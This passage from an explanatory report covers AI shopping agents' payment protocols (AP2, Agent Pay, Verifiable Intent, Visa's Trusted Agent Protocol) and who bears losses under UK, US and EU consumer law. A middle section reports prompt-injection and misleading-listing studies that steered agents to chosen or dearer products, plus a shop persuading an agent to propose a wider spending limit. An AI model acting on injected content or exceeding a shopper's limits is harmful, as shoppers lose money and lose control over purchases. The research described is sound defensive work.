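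The payment document goes to the credential provider, the company that holds the shopper's card details, such as the shopper's bank. The provider checks the shopper's signature on the limits and the agent's signature on the payment, then the amount, the shop and the expiry date. If every check passes, it releases a payment token for this order. The shop checks its own document against the order it signed and passes the token to its payment processor, which confirms that the token belongs to that order. The shop and the payment processor each return a signed receipt.

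However, AP2 also accepts limits signed with a trusted agent provider's key instead of the shopper's own, and the worked example in its documentation appears to use a provider's key. Such a signature proves only that the provider vouches for the shopper's consent, so the AI company is again the main source of evidence about its own agent.

The credential provider could also be a technology company's wallet rather than the shopper's bank. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Mandate* that AP2 doesn't define or change how issuers process payments. An issuer that isn't the credential provider may therefore receive little more than an ordinary approval request, unless the card network passes on the mandate.

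The process is simpler when the shopper is present, because they approve the finished order directly. According to AP2's own documentation, an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job. Signed limits matter most when an agent buys while the shopper is away, which surveys suggest few people want yet.

### The fields of the record

The table shows the main fields of AP2's *Payment Mandate* and *Checkout Mandate*, filled in for the running shoes. The shopper's bank is again the credential provider.

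| Field | Limit the shopper signs | Final purchase the agent signs | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | At most £150 | £139 | Bank |
| Shop | Three named shops | One of the three | Bank and shop |
| Product | Codes of acceptable size 8 pairs, quantity one | Code of the chosen pair, quantity one | Shop |
| Means of payment | The shopper's credit card | The same card | Bank |
| Expiry | Friday at midnight | Date and time of signing | Bank and shop |
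| Agent's key | The agent's public key | A signature made with the matching private key | Bank and shop |
| Order fingerprint | None yet | A code computed from the shop's signed order | Bank, shop and payment processor |

The fingerprint links the documents. If anyone changes the size, price or delivery terms in the order, the fingerprint changes too, and the payment no longer matches the order.

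The means-of-payment field can guard against the steering that worries the banks. A shopper who allows only a credit card keeps the right to a chargeback, even if a shop offers the agent £4 off for a bank transfer. But the agent drafts the limits, so the shopper has to notice if this one is missing.

Describing the product is harder. AP2's standard limit works by product code, so the agent has to list the acceptable pairs before the shopper goes to bed. The documentation's example is a gold trainer in women's size 9 that costs $199, under a one-hour limit of $200. The size appears only in the product's code and title. "Any running shoe in size 8" is not one of the standard limits, although developers can define new ones. An agent might miss a better pair that arrives overnight if its list is short, and could buy sandals within the £150 limit if it has no list.

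The record also has no standard field for the shopper's original words. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) used an earlier version of AP2, whose opening document, the "intent mandate", captured the shopper's goal. Version 0.2 records the limits that the agent derived from that goal. If the shopper typed "size 8" and the agent listed size 6 shoes, the signed record would show size 6, and only the chat history would reveal the mistake. This falls short of the six banks' request for a record that starts with what the customer asked the agent to do.

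AP2 does better on privacy because the payment document contains the shop, the amount and the fingerprint, but not the product. The bank can approve a £139 payment to a pharmacy without learning what was in the basket, and the details can be disclosed later if the customer disputes the payment. AP2 doesn't yet specify how long each company must keep its part of the record or how the bank would get the order from the shop. Its receipts cover only the acceptance of the order and the payment, so delivery and refunds need separate records.

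### When the agent tries to pay £180

Suppose the only suitable pair left costs £180. The agent signs a payment for that amount and sends it to the bank with the shopper's limits. AP2 stores money in the smallest unit of the currency, so the bank's software compares 18,000 pence with a maximum of 15,000. The check fails, so the bank releases no token and must return a signed receipt with an error code. The shopper's card is not charged.

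The agent can then look for a cheaper pair, since the limits remain valid until Friday, or ask the shopper to sign a higher limit. It can't raise the limit itself without invalidating the signature. If it requested a £150 token for a £180 order, the shop would be underpaid and could refuse the sale.

An ordinary card payment doesn't include this comparison. AP2 requires ordinary software to make it, even if the company making the comparison also uses an AI model, so the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the agent's reasons for spending £180 are.

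The check also counts delivery towards the £150 limit, because AP2 applies the limit to the final amount. Shoes at £148 with £6 delivery would fail. That protects the budget, but the shopper may wake up to find that the purchase failed over £4 they would happily have paid.

AP2 is still an early version, as the inconsistent documentation for this simple field shows. It defines the maximum as a whole number of pence or cents, but one of its examples gives a limit of 100.50. A developer who followed that example and entered 150 for £150 would set a limit of £1.50.

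### Who runs each scheme

Agent Pay is one of two related Mastercard products. The website Legal Context Protocol lists Agent Pay's parts as registration of each agent, payment tokens issued for agents, and a changing security code that fits into the normal card fields on a checkout page. A shop can therefore accept the code without rebuilding its checkout.

Mastercard developed the other product, Verifiable Intent, with Google. It links the shopper's identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting purchase in one record, and the shopper starts it with a biometric check such as a fingerprint, according to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes its layers. The base layer is a credential that identifies the shopper's key. The shopper signs limits with that key, and the agent then signs a document with the payment details for the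 card network and another with the order for the shop.

According to the Verifiable Intent project's own description, software enforces the amount and the payee, while details such as product name, brand and colour are only descriptive. A purchase of shoes in the wrong colour could therefore pass the automatic checks.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol applies at a different stage, when the agent arrives at the shop's website. Visa developed it with the internet company Cloudflare and announced it in October 2025. The agent signs its requests to the website, and the shop checks the signature against the public keys of agents Visa has approved. The shop can then tell a shopper's agent from a script testing stolen cards.

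EMVCo (2026), which the major card networks own, published a draft framework on 1 September, three weeks before the banks' report, and invited comments until the end of the month. The draft concentrates on long-lasting permissions. For example, a shopper might let an agent replace worn-out running shoes whenever necessary, for up to £300 a year. No single signed document shows how much of the £300 the agent has already spent. AP2 has a budget limit, but whoever enforces it has to keep track of earlier payments, which is difficult if different companies handle them.

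EMVCo proposes "Intent Services", shared systems where companies could register, look up and update a shopper's permission before, during and after a purchase. These would solve the running-total problem. However, a few systems would then hold the records of what people want to buy, so the rules on who can access them would be important. EMVCo may cover the identification of agents, and a marker to show the issuer that an agent took part, in later publications. That marker is close to what the six banks wanted from a disclosure rule.

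| Scheme | Who runs it | What it mainly covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google, which has contributed it to the FIDO Alliance | Signed limits, orders, payments and receipts | Version 0.2 |
| Agent Pay | Mastercard | Registered agents and payment tokens | In use |
| Verifiable Intent | Mastercard, with Google | A signed link between shopper, limits and purchase | Draft version 0.1 |
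| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa, with Cloudflare | Recognition of agents by shops | Published; Visa reports live agent payments |
| FIDO Alliance specifications | An alliance of technology, payment and other companies | Common rules for delegating tasks and payments to agents | In development |
| EMVCo framework | The card networks' technical body | Shared tracking of permissions over time | Draft |

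### Whether the schemes work together

In principle, these schemes fit together fairly well. A shop could recognise an agent through Visa's protocol, read the shopper's limits in an AP2 document and take payment with a token. Mastercard built Verifiable Intent to work with AP2 and other agent protocols, as PPC Land's *Mastercard and Google's new trust layer could reshape how AI buys* reports. EMVCo presents its proposal as an addition to Verifiable Intent.

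Companies are trying to turn these designs into shared standards through the FIDO Alliance. On 28 April 2026, the alliance announced plans to develop specifications for payments by agents, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group working on these specifications. For a parallel group on how people delegate tasks to agents, the alliance lists chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and includes Amazon among the vice-chairs. PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* points out that donating AP2 also keeps Google deeply involved in the field.

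Compatible designs don't guarantee that a particular purchase will use them. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Walmart, Shopify and Target support, connects agents to shops' order systems. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, signed mandates apply only if both the shop and the agent's platform declare support for them. Otherwise, the purchase can still go ahead without a mandate. A shop that wants to serve every agent may have to support several schemes for some time, and Meta is developing Poppy, another way for agents to identify themselves.

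### How much shoppers use them

Andrew Shikiar, the head of the FIDO Alliance, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that Agent Pay supports purchases by AI in retail and travel, and that Visa's agent payments have moved beyond pilots. He doesn't give a number of transactions for either, and describes "hesitation every time the stakes get high enough to matter". The FIDO Alliance benefits if companies adopt common standards, but his account of limited use is fairly candid.

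Signed mandates seem to be further from wide use than tokens. When Aviv and colleagues studied AP2 in August, they found no complete public deployment, so they had to build their own. Mastercard cites a survey in which 83% of brands were not ready for payments by agents.

Mastercard also reports that purchases involving agents make up 0.4% of global online shopping by number and 0.2% by value. Worldwide online sales are roughly $6 trillion a year, so 0.2% would be about $12 billion. The agent orders that Stripe recorded over the long Black Friday weekend would come to less than $2 billion a year at that pace. Stripe is only one processor, which may explain some of the difference, but Mastercard's figure probably also counts purchases in which an agent helped and a person paid.

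Jiang and colleagues note that x402, a protocol for payments inside ordinary web requests, handled more than 75 million transactions in 30 days, according to x402's own figures. Software uses it to pay for access to online resources such as data, so the total is little evidence of how people buy consumer goods such as shoes.

### A valid purchase of the wrong shoes

A misled agent can make a bad purchase without breaking any signed limit. Debi and colleagues built an AP2 shopping agent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. Without interference, its rankings fitted the request. When the researchers hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all 10 trials. The signatures would still have been valid, because the agent made its bad decision before anyone signed anything. The test shows that the protection begins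 only at signing, though ten trials of one request with one model don't give a general failure rate.

A larger study, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), found that an attacker may not need to give the agent an instruction. Adding a plausible factual claim to a listing, for instance about stock, moved an agent running on a Google model of the kind AP2's sample agents use from a cheaper product to a more expensive one in 73.3% of tests. The final order matched the listing exactly, so the documents showed no sign of a problem. The attack succeeded to some extent against all 17 Google models tested, while one of two models from other companies was fooled only 1.2% of the time. Models can evidently learn to resist the attack, but a shop or bank can't tell from a signed mandate whether the agent's model has.

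Louck and colleagues quote AP2's security document, which calls "preventing prompt injection attacks" infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. AP2 is designed to limit the damage instead. If a false claim moves the agent from a £110 pair to a £145 pair, the shopper loses £35, and the £150 limit prevents a much larger loss.

This works only if somebody sets the limits. Louck and colleagues found that Google's sample agent for purchases with the shopper present set none and relied on the shopper to catch mistakes in the final order. The sample for purchases when the shopper is absent did limit the amount and the payee. Developers often start from sample code, so missing limits can carry over into real products.

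An attacker can also try to widen the limits before the shopper signs them. In a demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a shopper wanted a camera for at most $50. A dishonest shop claimed that the checkout needed some headroom, and the agent proposed a limit of $80 with no restriction on who could receive the money. The shopper accepted the explanation and signed, and the shop then charged $80, a payment that would pass every later check. The researchers recommend that the approval screen show the exact maximum, make clear when the payee is unrestricted, and reject a limit higher than the shopper first gave.

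Louck and colleagues propose further checks. Their software compares the final order with the listing the agent saw, and ties each request for payment details to the right customer's session. In their tests, it blocked orders that didn't match the listing and attempts to fetch another customer's payment details, without stopping any legitimate purchases. It couldn't block the misleading factual claim, because the order matched the listing. In that case, it asked the shopper to confirm spending that the signed limits didn't cover. A stated budget reduces the number of these questions, but the shopper who has gone to bed can't answer the rest.

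### Honest signatures and dishonest shops

A shop's signature proves that the holder of a certain key agreed to sell certain shoes at a certain price. It doesn't prove that the shoes exist, and a fake shop can sign an order as easily as a real one. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) points out that AP2 and the Agentic Commerce Protocol don't check whether the goods delivered match the listing.

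AP2's best defence here is a list of approved shops. If the shopper names three established shops, the bank will refuse a payment to a fourth. But the agent usually proposes the list, and if it includes a convincing copy of a real shop, the shopper may approve the copy. AP2 also divides the checking in a way that helps a dishonest seller. The bank checks the amount and the payee, while the shop checks whether the product is one the shopper allowed. A shop that wants to get rid of size 6 shoes could skip that check. The signed record would expose this, but only after the shopper had paid.

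The same difficulty affects software that represents a shop. Agents can find each other through "agent cards", files that describe what an agent does and who runs it. The standard lets publishers sign these files but doesn't require it. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) stresses that a valid signature shows who published a card and that nobody has altered it, but not that its claims are true. Similarly, *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) notes that an honest shop can send a message that is valid in form but based on out-of-date stock or price information.

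### Gaps between one check and the next

Other researchers have looked for faults in the protocols themselves, which would remain even if nobody could mislead the agent. Jiang and colleagues translated the written rules of four payment protocols into a form that a computer can search for contradictions. They found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies, including 10 in AP2 and five in the Agentic Commerce Protocol. The rest were in x402 and another protocol for web payments.

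Most of these faults arise between steps that are each correct. For instance, if a payment goes through but the reply is lost, a second attempt can charge the customer again. One check in AP2's software compares shops by a fixed identity number. If a number is missing, it compares only names and web addresses, so it could accept a different business with the same name and address. For each fault, the researchers worked out a small change to the rules that would remove it. They caution that the 40 findings are not proven weaknesses in live systems, since real products may add checks that the written rules lack.

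Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats to AP2, rated eight of them as high, and demonstrated all eight in their own test system. One of the eight involves the fraud-risk information sent with a payment. In Google's reference software, the agent could write that information itself, and nobody verified it. A criminal with a stolen card and a specially built agent could therefore claim that the cardholder had already passed an extra security check. A bank can prevent this simply by refusing any risk information that an approved source has not signed.

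*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) measured structural flaws on three platforms and found that adding one layer of checks outside the platforms closed most of the gaps. This is encouraging, and it is fairly normal for researchers to find many faults in new protocols. Companies can add a missing check in a few lines of code, but they need a better model to fix an agent's judgement. Attacks on that judgement also leave the signatures valid.

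### Agents that use the ordinary checkout page

Most agent orders on Forter's network in late November went through shops' own pages. These purchases don't need a signed mandate, because a web form has no field for one and the shop doesn't send back a signed order.

Some of the protection can still apply to these purchases. Mastercard's changing security code fits into ordinary card fields, and the single-use cards that Muse gets through Link work at shops that don't support mandates. Visa's protocol applies to visits to a shop's website, so an agent could in principle identify itself there and then use the normal checkout. If Muse had identified itself this way at Amazon, that would have removed one of Amazon's stated reasons for the block.

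The full audit trail is much harder to add without the shop's involvement, because the shop has to sign a record of what it sold. Large retailers and shop platforms can add signing once for many sellers. A small shop with its own website has little reason to add it while agents bring in few orders, and there is little point in agents requiring mandates while most shops don't support them.

Until that changes, the £150 limit on most agent purchases will be a setting in the agent or the wallet. A well-designed wallet can enforce it as strictly as an AP2 check would. But if size 6 shoes arrive, the shopper will probably have a chat history, an order confirmation and a card statement from three different companies, with no signature linking them.

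## Who bears the loss when an agent's purchase goes wrong

If the wrong shoes arrive, the shopper also has to work out who owes a refund. The six banks said consumers don't know whether they are protected or whom to approach. Lawyers are unsure too. According to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, attorneys think agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

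Shoppers are fairly well protected if they pay by credit card and the shop never delivers, but much less so if the agent makes a mistake.

### Whether the shopper authorised the payment

For debit cards and bank transfers, the main American rules are in Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. National Law Review's *Fraud Exception to Unauthorized Electronic Transfers Under the Electronic Funds Transfer Act* quotes the act's definition of an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer started "without actual authority" and that gave the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access to, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

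The regulation's official commentary applies the exclusion to a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. If a father lends his son a debit card for groceries and the son buys a games console, the father has to pay for the console.

*Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade body for retail banks, warns that the same exclusion may make consumers liable for their agents' mistakes. That reading would benefit banks, but it follows the exclusion's wording closely.

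Regulation E's wording doesn't quite fit an AI agent. It defines a person as a human being or an organisation, according to the copy published by the legal database Lexaris, so the software can't be the "person" who received the card. A court might decide that the shopper furnished the card to the company that runs the agent, or it might treat the agent as the shopper's tool and the payment as the shopper's own, and the shopper would be liable either way.

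A payment token might give the shopper a better argument. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) definition of an access device covers a card, code "or other means of access", which probably includes a token. But a shopper who gives an agent a token limited to $150 at one shop has arguably not furnished access to anything beyond that.

The test under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, is whether the person or agent using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". An agent told to spend up to $150 has actual authority to do that. Implied authority covers what the task normally requires, such as paying for delivery. Apparent authority depends on what the shopper's conduct leads others to believe. If the shopper saves a card in the agent's wallet, the shop and the issuer may reasonably assume that the agent can use it, since they can't see a limit set in the chat.

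Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a debit card payment or bank transfer counts as authorised only if the customer consented in the way agreed with the bank. If the customer denies consenting, the bank must produce evidence, and a record that someone used the card details is not necessarily enough. For credit cards, section 83 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 protects the cardholder when another person used the card and was not acting, "or to be treated as acting, as the debtor's agent". Parliament had human agents in mind, and it is unclear how the phrase applies to software.

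### The agent orders size 6

If the agent orders size 8 running shoes and the shop sends size 6, the shop has broken the contract and owes a refund or replacement. If the agent orders size 6 by mistake, the shop has sent what the order specified.

The order probably still binds the shopper. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, adopted by 49 states, lets "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The shopper therefore pays first, and a chargeback for goods "not as described" should fail because the seller's description was correct.

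A British shopper has a simpler remedy that doesn't depend on whose mistake it was. The Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 let consumers cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery. The shop must refund the price and standard delivery, though the shopper may have to pay to return the shoes. EU consumers have a similar right. US federal law gives no general right to return online purchases, so an American shopper depends on the shop's returns policy or a promise such as Link's free returns for Muse users.

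The shop would be responsible if it caused the mistake, for example if its own sales agent wrongly claimed that this brand's size 6 fits like a size 8. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) explains that in Britain a business answers for its AI agent as it would for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. It is less clear whether a false statement that only the shopper's software read counts as misleading the shopper.

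### The agent spends £180 against a £150 limit

If the limit is built into a token or wallet, a £180 payment should fail. If a faulty wallet lets it through, the shopper has a good claim against the wallet's provider. A limit that exists only in the chat is a harder case.

American law favours the bank. Under the official commentary on both regulations, the customer is liable when someone allowed to use the card exceeds the customer's limits, unless the customer has already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Neither regulation treats a payment as unauthorised if the consumer benefits from it, so a shopper who keeps the shoes can't dispute the payment on that ground.

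A British shopper could argue that they consented only to a payment of up to £150. The regulations allow consent to be given through the shop or a licensed payment initiation provider, and an agent that fills in a saved card number is usually neither. The argument would fail if the shopper had approved a 3-D Secure challenge showing £180. A bank could also rely on apparent authority. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' disputes with banks, has used this idea when people let someone else use their card.

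If the issuer accepts that the £180 payment was unauthorised, it refunds the shopper and may recover the money from the shop through a chargeback, which would be hard on an honest shop that couldn't see the limit. The shop could try to recover the money from the agent's operator, but it may have no contract with the operator, and a lawsuit over one pair of shoes would cost far more than the shop could recover. For most British shoppers, returning the shoes within 14 days would be much easier than arguing about whether they consented to the payment.

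### The shoes never arrive

When an agent pays a fake shop, the shopper has usually authorised the payment but is the victim of a purchase scam. Who bears the loss then depends most on the payment method.

Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act gives a British credit card customer the same claim against the card issuer as against the shop for breach of contract or misrepresentation. It applies to items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, so it covers the £139 running shoes. The issuer has to pay even if the shop has disappeared, but it can then seek the money from the shop or, through a chargeback, from the shop's bank. If the fake shop has emptied its account, its bank may bear the loss.

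Section 75 depends on a direct enough link between the cardholder, the issuer and the shop. If an agent's operator pays the shop and then charges the shopper's card, the shopper has paid the operator rather than the shop, and the link may be broken. Single-use virtual cards might also break it, depending on who issues them and how the money moves.

American credit card customers can report non-delivery as a billing error under Regulation Z. They have 60 days from the relevant statement to write to the issuer, and can withhold the disputed amount during the investigation, which can last up to 90 days. Regulation E has no equivalent rule, so debit card customers depend on the networks' chargeback rules. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds to dispute an agent's purchase.

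If the agent pays by bank transfer, a British customer may be able to use the scam reimbursement rules that took effect in October 2024. They cover transfers between British accounts, up to £85,000. The customer's bank normally has to pay within five business days, and the bank that received the money covers half. Farley's *Agentic commerce will be won on trust, not automation* cites UK Finance figures showing that purchase scams made up 71% of these cases in 2024 and that 85% of purchase scams began online.

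Banks may deduct up to £100 from each claim, so the shopper could get back as little as £39 of the £139. A £4 discount for paying by transfer would be poor compensation for that risk.

The rules are also written for cases where a criminal deceives a consumer into transferring money. If the shopper never saw the fake shop, a bank could argue that the criminal deceived only the agent. That would be harsh, since the shopper has lost the same amount, and the ombudsman might well reject the argument. A bank can also refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning. It isn't settled whether a bank could refuse a claim if an agent clicked past the warning before the shopper could read it.

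In the United States, someone who sends a bank transfer to a fake shop generally has no federal right to a refund, because they authorised the payment.

### An attacker takes over the agent

If a criminal steals a card number from an agent's chat history and uses it, the payment is unauthorised, and the law on this is fairly clear. In its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), the CFPB explains that a consumer tricked into giving away account information has not "furnished" access to the thief, and that a bank can't use the consumer's carelessness to decide who is liable.

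Prompt injection is a harder case because the shopper gave the card to the agent, which then followed a criminal's hidden instructions. The shopper can argue that the criminal started the payment and never had permission, while the bank can reply that the agent had permission and merely exceeded it. The CFPB's reasoning about fraud supports the shopper, but the CFPB did not write it with agents in mind.

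If the payment is unauthorised, the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act (GovInfo copy) limits the customer's basic liability to $50. This can rise to $500 if the customer doesn't report a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering this, and it can rise further for transfers made after the customer has left a statement unchallenged for 60 days. The bank can't charge the customer for any of an unauthorised payment unless it has first explained these rules, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*.

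Several banks have tried to settle who bears the loss through their contracts, including Citi, whose terms apply even if an agent is hacked. The Wells Fargo agreement, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, covers about 70 million digital banking customers. It deems an agent's instructions "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification" and requires customers to monitor their agents themselves.

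These clauses may have less effect than they appear. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it and puts the burden of proving authorisation on the bank. If a hijacked agent's payment is unauthorised in law, the bank can't use a contract to change that. But if the exclusion for furnished access applies, the bank doesn't need the clause. The clauses could still discourage customers from making valid claims.

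In Britain, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised debit card payment or transfer by the end of the next business day after learning of it. For an unauthorised online purchase from a shop, the customer owes nothing unless they acted fraudulently. But if an attacker uses the agent to transfer money straight out of the account, the bank could refuse to refund a customer who had been grossly negligent with their login details. It might argue that giving an agent the password was gross negligence.

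After refunding a fraudulent card payment, the bank that issued the card can often recover the money from the shop, but usually not if the payment passed 3-D Secure. If an agent passes that check by reading a one-time code from the shopper's messages, the loss from an attack could therefore fall on the bank instead of the shop.

### Protection by payment method

The table shows the usual position for a £139 or $139 purchase, assuming that the customer reports the problem promptly.

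| Payment method | Shop never delivers, Britain | Shop never delivers, US | Unauthorised payment, Britain | Unauthorised payment, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Section 75 claim or chargeback | Billing error claim or chargeback | No liability for an online purchase | At most $50 by law; usually nothing under network rules |
| Debit card | Chargeback | Chargeback | Full refund for an online purchase | Usually at most $50 by law; usually nothing under network rules |
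| Bank transfer | Scam reimbursement, less up to £100 | No general right to a refund | Refund unless the customer was grossly negligent, less up to £35 | Usually at most $50 by law |
| Stablecoin | No standard way to reverse the payment | No standard way to reverse the payment | No clear right to a refund | Unclear whether Regulation E applies |

A stablecoin is a digital token designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. Once a stablecoin payment goes through, normally only the recipient can send the money back. A wallet provider could promise refunds, but the payment system itself has no equivalent of a chargeback.

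The Consumer Bankers Association expects some agents to choose these systems because they may cost merchants less than cards. It warns that consumers could benefit from lower prices at first and later be left unprotected. Its members earn money from cards, but these systems do offer consumers less protection. In January 2025, the CFPB proposed to interpret Regulation E as covering some digital currency accounts, then withdrew the proposal in May. The federal stablecoin law passed that July deals mainly with issuers' reserves and the right to redeem tokens, not with purchase disputes.

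EU rules on unauthorised payments resemble Britain's because both come from the same EU directive. Customers can generally be liable for up to €50, or more if they were grossly negligent. EU law has no general equivalent of section 75, so a shopper who paid a fake shop by card usually relies on a chargeback or on national law.

Australia's main protection against unauthorised payments is the ePayments Code, which banks choose to join. It doesn't cover a payment that somebody makes with the customer's "knowledge and consent". A shopper who tells an agent to buy shoes has consented to a purchase, but it is debatable whether they have consented to one that costs $30 too much. Customers who voluntarily share a passcode can also lose protection.

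### Chargebacks and false disputes

Card networks' rules fill some gaps in the law. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, all the major American networks promise that cardholders won't be liable for unauthorised payments, which is more than federal law requires. But the promise depends on what counts as unauthorised. Mastercard's *Building trust and security in agentic commerce* acknowledges that traditional assumptions about intent, authentication and liability "no longer hold" when agents act for users.

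How a customer describes the problem can affect the result of a dispute. A customer who says "My agent bought the wrong shoes" is describing a purchase they allowed, but one who says "I don't recognise this payment" is claiming fraud, and if that claim succeeds the shop may lose both the shoes and the money. Some customers may honestly not recognise an order their agent placed overnight, while others may regret a purchase and blame the agent.

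Shops already face false fraud claims, but agents make them harder to disprove. Under Visa's rules, a shop can fight a fraud claim by showing that the order's details, including either the IP address or the device, match those of two earlier, undisputed orders. An order placed by an agent in a company's data centre may match on neither, although the agent's later orders might match each other. A signed mandate would be better evidence, but few purchases have one.

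The Consumer Bankers Association adds that shops may be unable to identify the customer if thousands of agents pay through one shared wallet. It also worries that agents might routinely use chargebacks to resolve complaints instead of contacting the shop. Software could file a dispute in seconds, and the present system was built for people who rarely file one. No published figures show how often either problem occurs.

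The association gives an example of an honest dispute in which a shopper orders "five apples" and the agent interprets this as five pounds and buys about 20. The shopper may ask the agent's provider for a refund, then ask the shop to take back the extra fruit, and finally call the bank. The example supports the banks' claim that consumers don't know whom to approach. The shop is usually the best place to start because it can refund the order quickly, and the issuer comes next. But the company whose software made the mistake may owe the shopper very little.

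### What AI companies accept in their terms

OpenAI's 2025 terms for American consumers capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was higher. Anthropic's set the cap the same way but counted only six months of payments. A subscriber paying $20 a month could therefore claim up to $240 from OpenAI and $120 from Anthropic.

These caps would easily cover a $30 overspend. The bigger obstacle is proving that the company owes anything, because the terms also offer the service "as is" and warn users that its output may be wrong. OpenAI's terms require arbitration for most American disputes and rule out class actions, so thousands of people who each lost $30 couldn't easily sue together.

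Robinhood's terms go further and make customers assume "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", according to American Banker, as quoted by the technology site XOOMAR.

Companies can't always enforce such terms. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that sells a service to consumers can't exclude its duty to use reasonable care and skill. A shopper could argue that ignoring a clear £150 limit falls short of that standard. This would be harder to argue about a free agent, because it may be unclear whether the law on paid services applies.

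An AI company could also take on a bank's duties under Regulation E. According to the CFPB, the regulation's definition of a "financial institution" includes any company that holds a consumer's account, or that issues a means of access and agrees to provide electronic transfers. An operator with its own wallet could meet that definition, depending on how the wallet works. One that passes the payment to Stripe is probably less likely to meet it.

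### What regulators have said

American regulators have mostly relied on existing rules to cover agents. When the Consumer Bankers Association published its white paper in January 2026, federal regulators had issued no specific guidance on agents in consumer payments and had not indicated that any was coming. In 2025, Congress repealed a CFPB rule that would have let the bureau inspect the largest digital wallet companies.

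*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies have since left agentic AI out of their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction. The regulators reportedly examining banks' liability terms in December may help customers sooner. If they find those terms unfair, that could limit what banks put in their contracts, but it wouldn't make AI companies pay for their agents' mistakes.

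In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that "if an AI agent you use does something illegal, you are responsible". Ashurst's *Free agent?* notes that the CMA can fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover. The guidance would matter if a shop's agent misled customers or an operator secretly favoured businesses that paid it. But an honest mistake in a single order may break no consumer law, so the guidance leaves much of the shoe problem unsolved.

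The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, has been less specific. At the end of 2025, it joined the CMA and two other regulators in calling for views on agentic AI, according to TLT's *Agentic AI*. In January 2026, it opened a review of AI's long-term effects on retail financial services, including agents that act for consumers. The FCA has generally preferred to apply its existing rules instead of writing separate ones for AI.

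In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove that a company's fault had caused their loss. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a shopper who only paid too much for shoes can't claim under them.

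### Whether agent operators should share the losses

At a banking conference in November, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reports. The American banks' new terms instead put the loss on the customer. Colliander noted in *Bankerna* (2026) that some of these banks are also building AI assistants, and customers could fairly ask whether the banks will accept responsibility for those assistants' mistakes.

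There is a good case for making the operator pay when an agent breaks a clear limit. The operator has the shopper's instruction, can add a simple check on the price, and can correct a fault for every user at once. A shopper can do little to prevent the mistake except watch the agent, which removes much of the benefit of using one.

Operators might be able to afford to refund purchases that go wrong. If one order in 200 went wrong and the operator refunded it in full, the cost would be about $1.09 averaged over all orders, based on the $218 average that Forter recorded for agent orders. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody has published the real error rate. Returned goods would lower the cost.

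Operators have a stronger objection when the instruction is vague. If a shopper asks for "good running shoes" and dislikes the result, a full refund would make the operator pay for the shopper's change of mind. Operators might respond by asking shoppers to approve every purchase. Large companies could also absorb refunds more easily than small developers, which might leave shoppers with fewer agents to choose from.

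Scam rules offer some models for sharing losses. Britain splits reimbursement between the sending and receiving banks, but doesn't require the technology company where the scam began to contribute. EU lawmakers agreed in November 2025 that online platforms should compensate banks in some cases if they knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, passed the same year, lets the government impose duties on banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms, and victims can seek compensation from firms that break them. An AI agent that repeatedly recommended a fake shop that had been reported would be a good candidate for this kind of rule, though neither the EU nor the Australian scheme was designed around shopping agents.

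The Consumer Bankers Association prefers private network rules that would bind AI developers, shops, marketplaces and banks. It thinks new legislation is unlikely soon and may be unnecessary. Card networks could act faster than legislators. They could, for example, require operators to accept certain losses before their agents can receive payment tokens. This rule wouldn't cover an agent that types an ordinary card number into a shop's checkout page, because its operator may have no agreement with the network.
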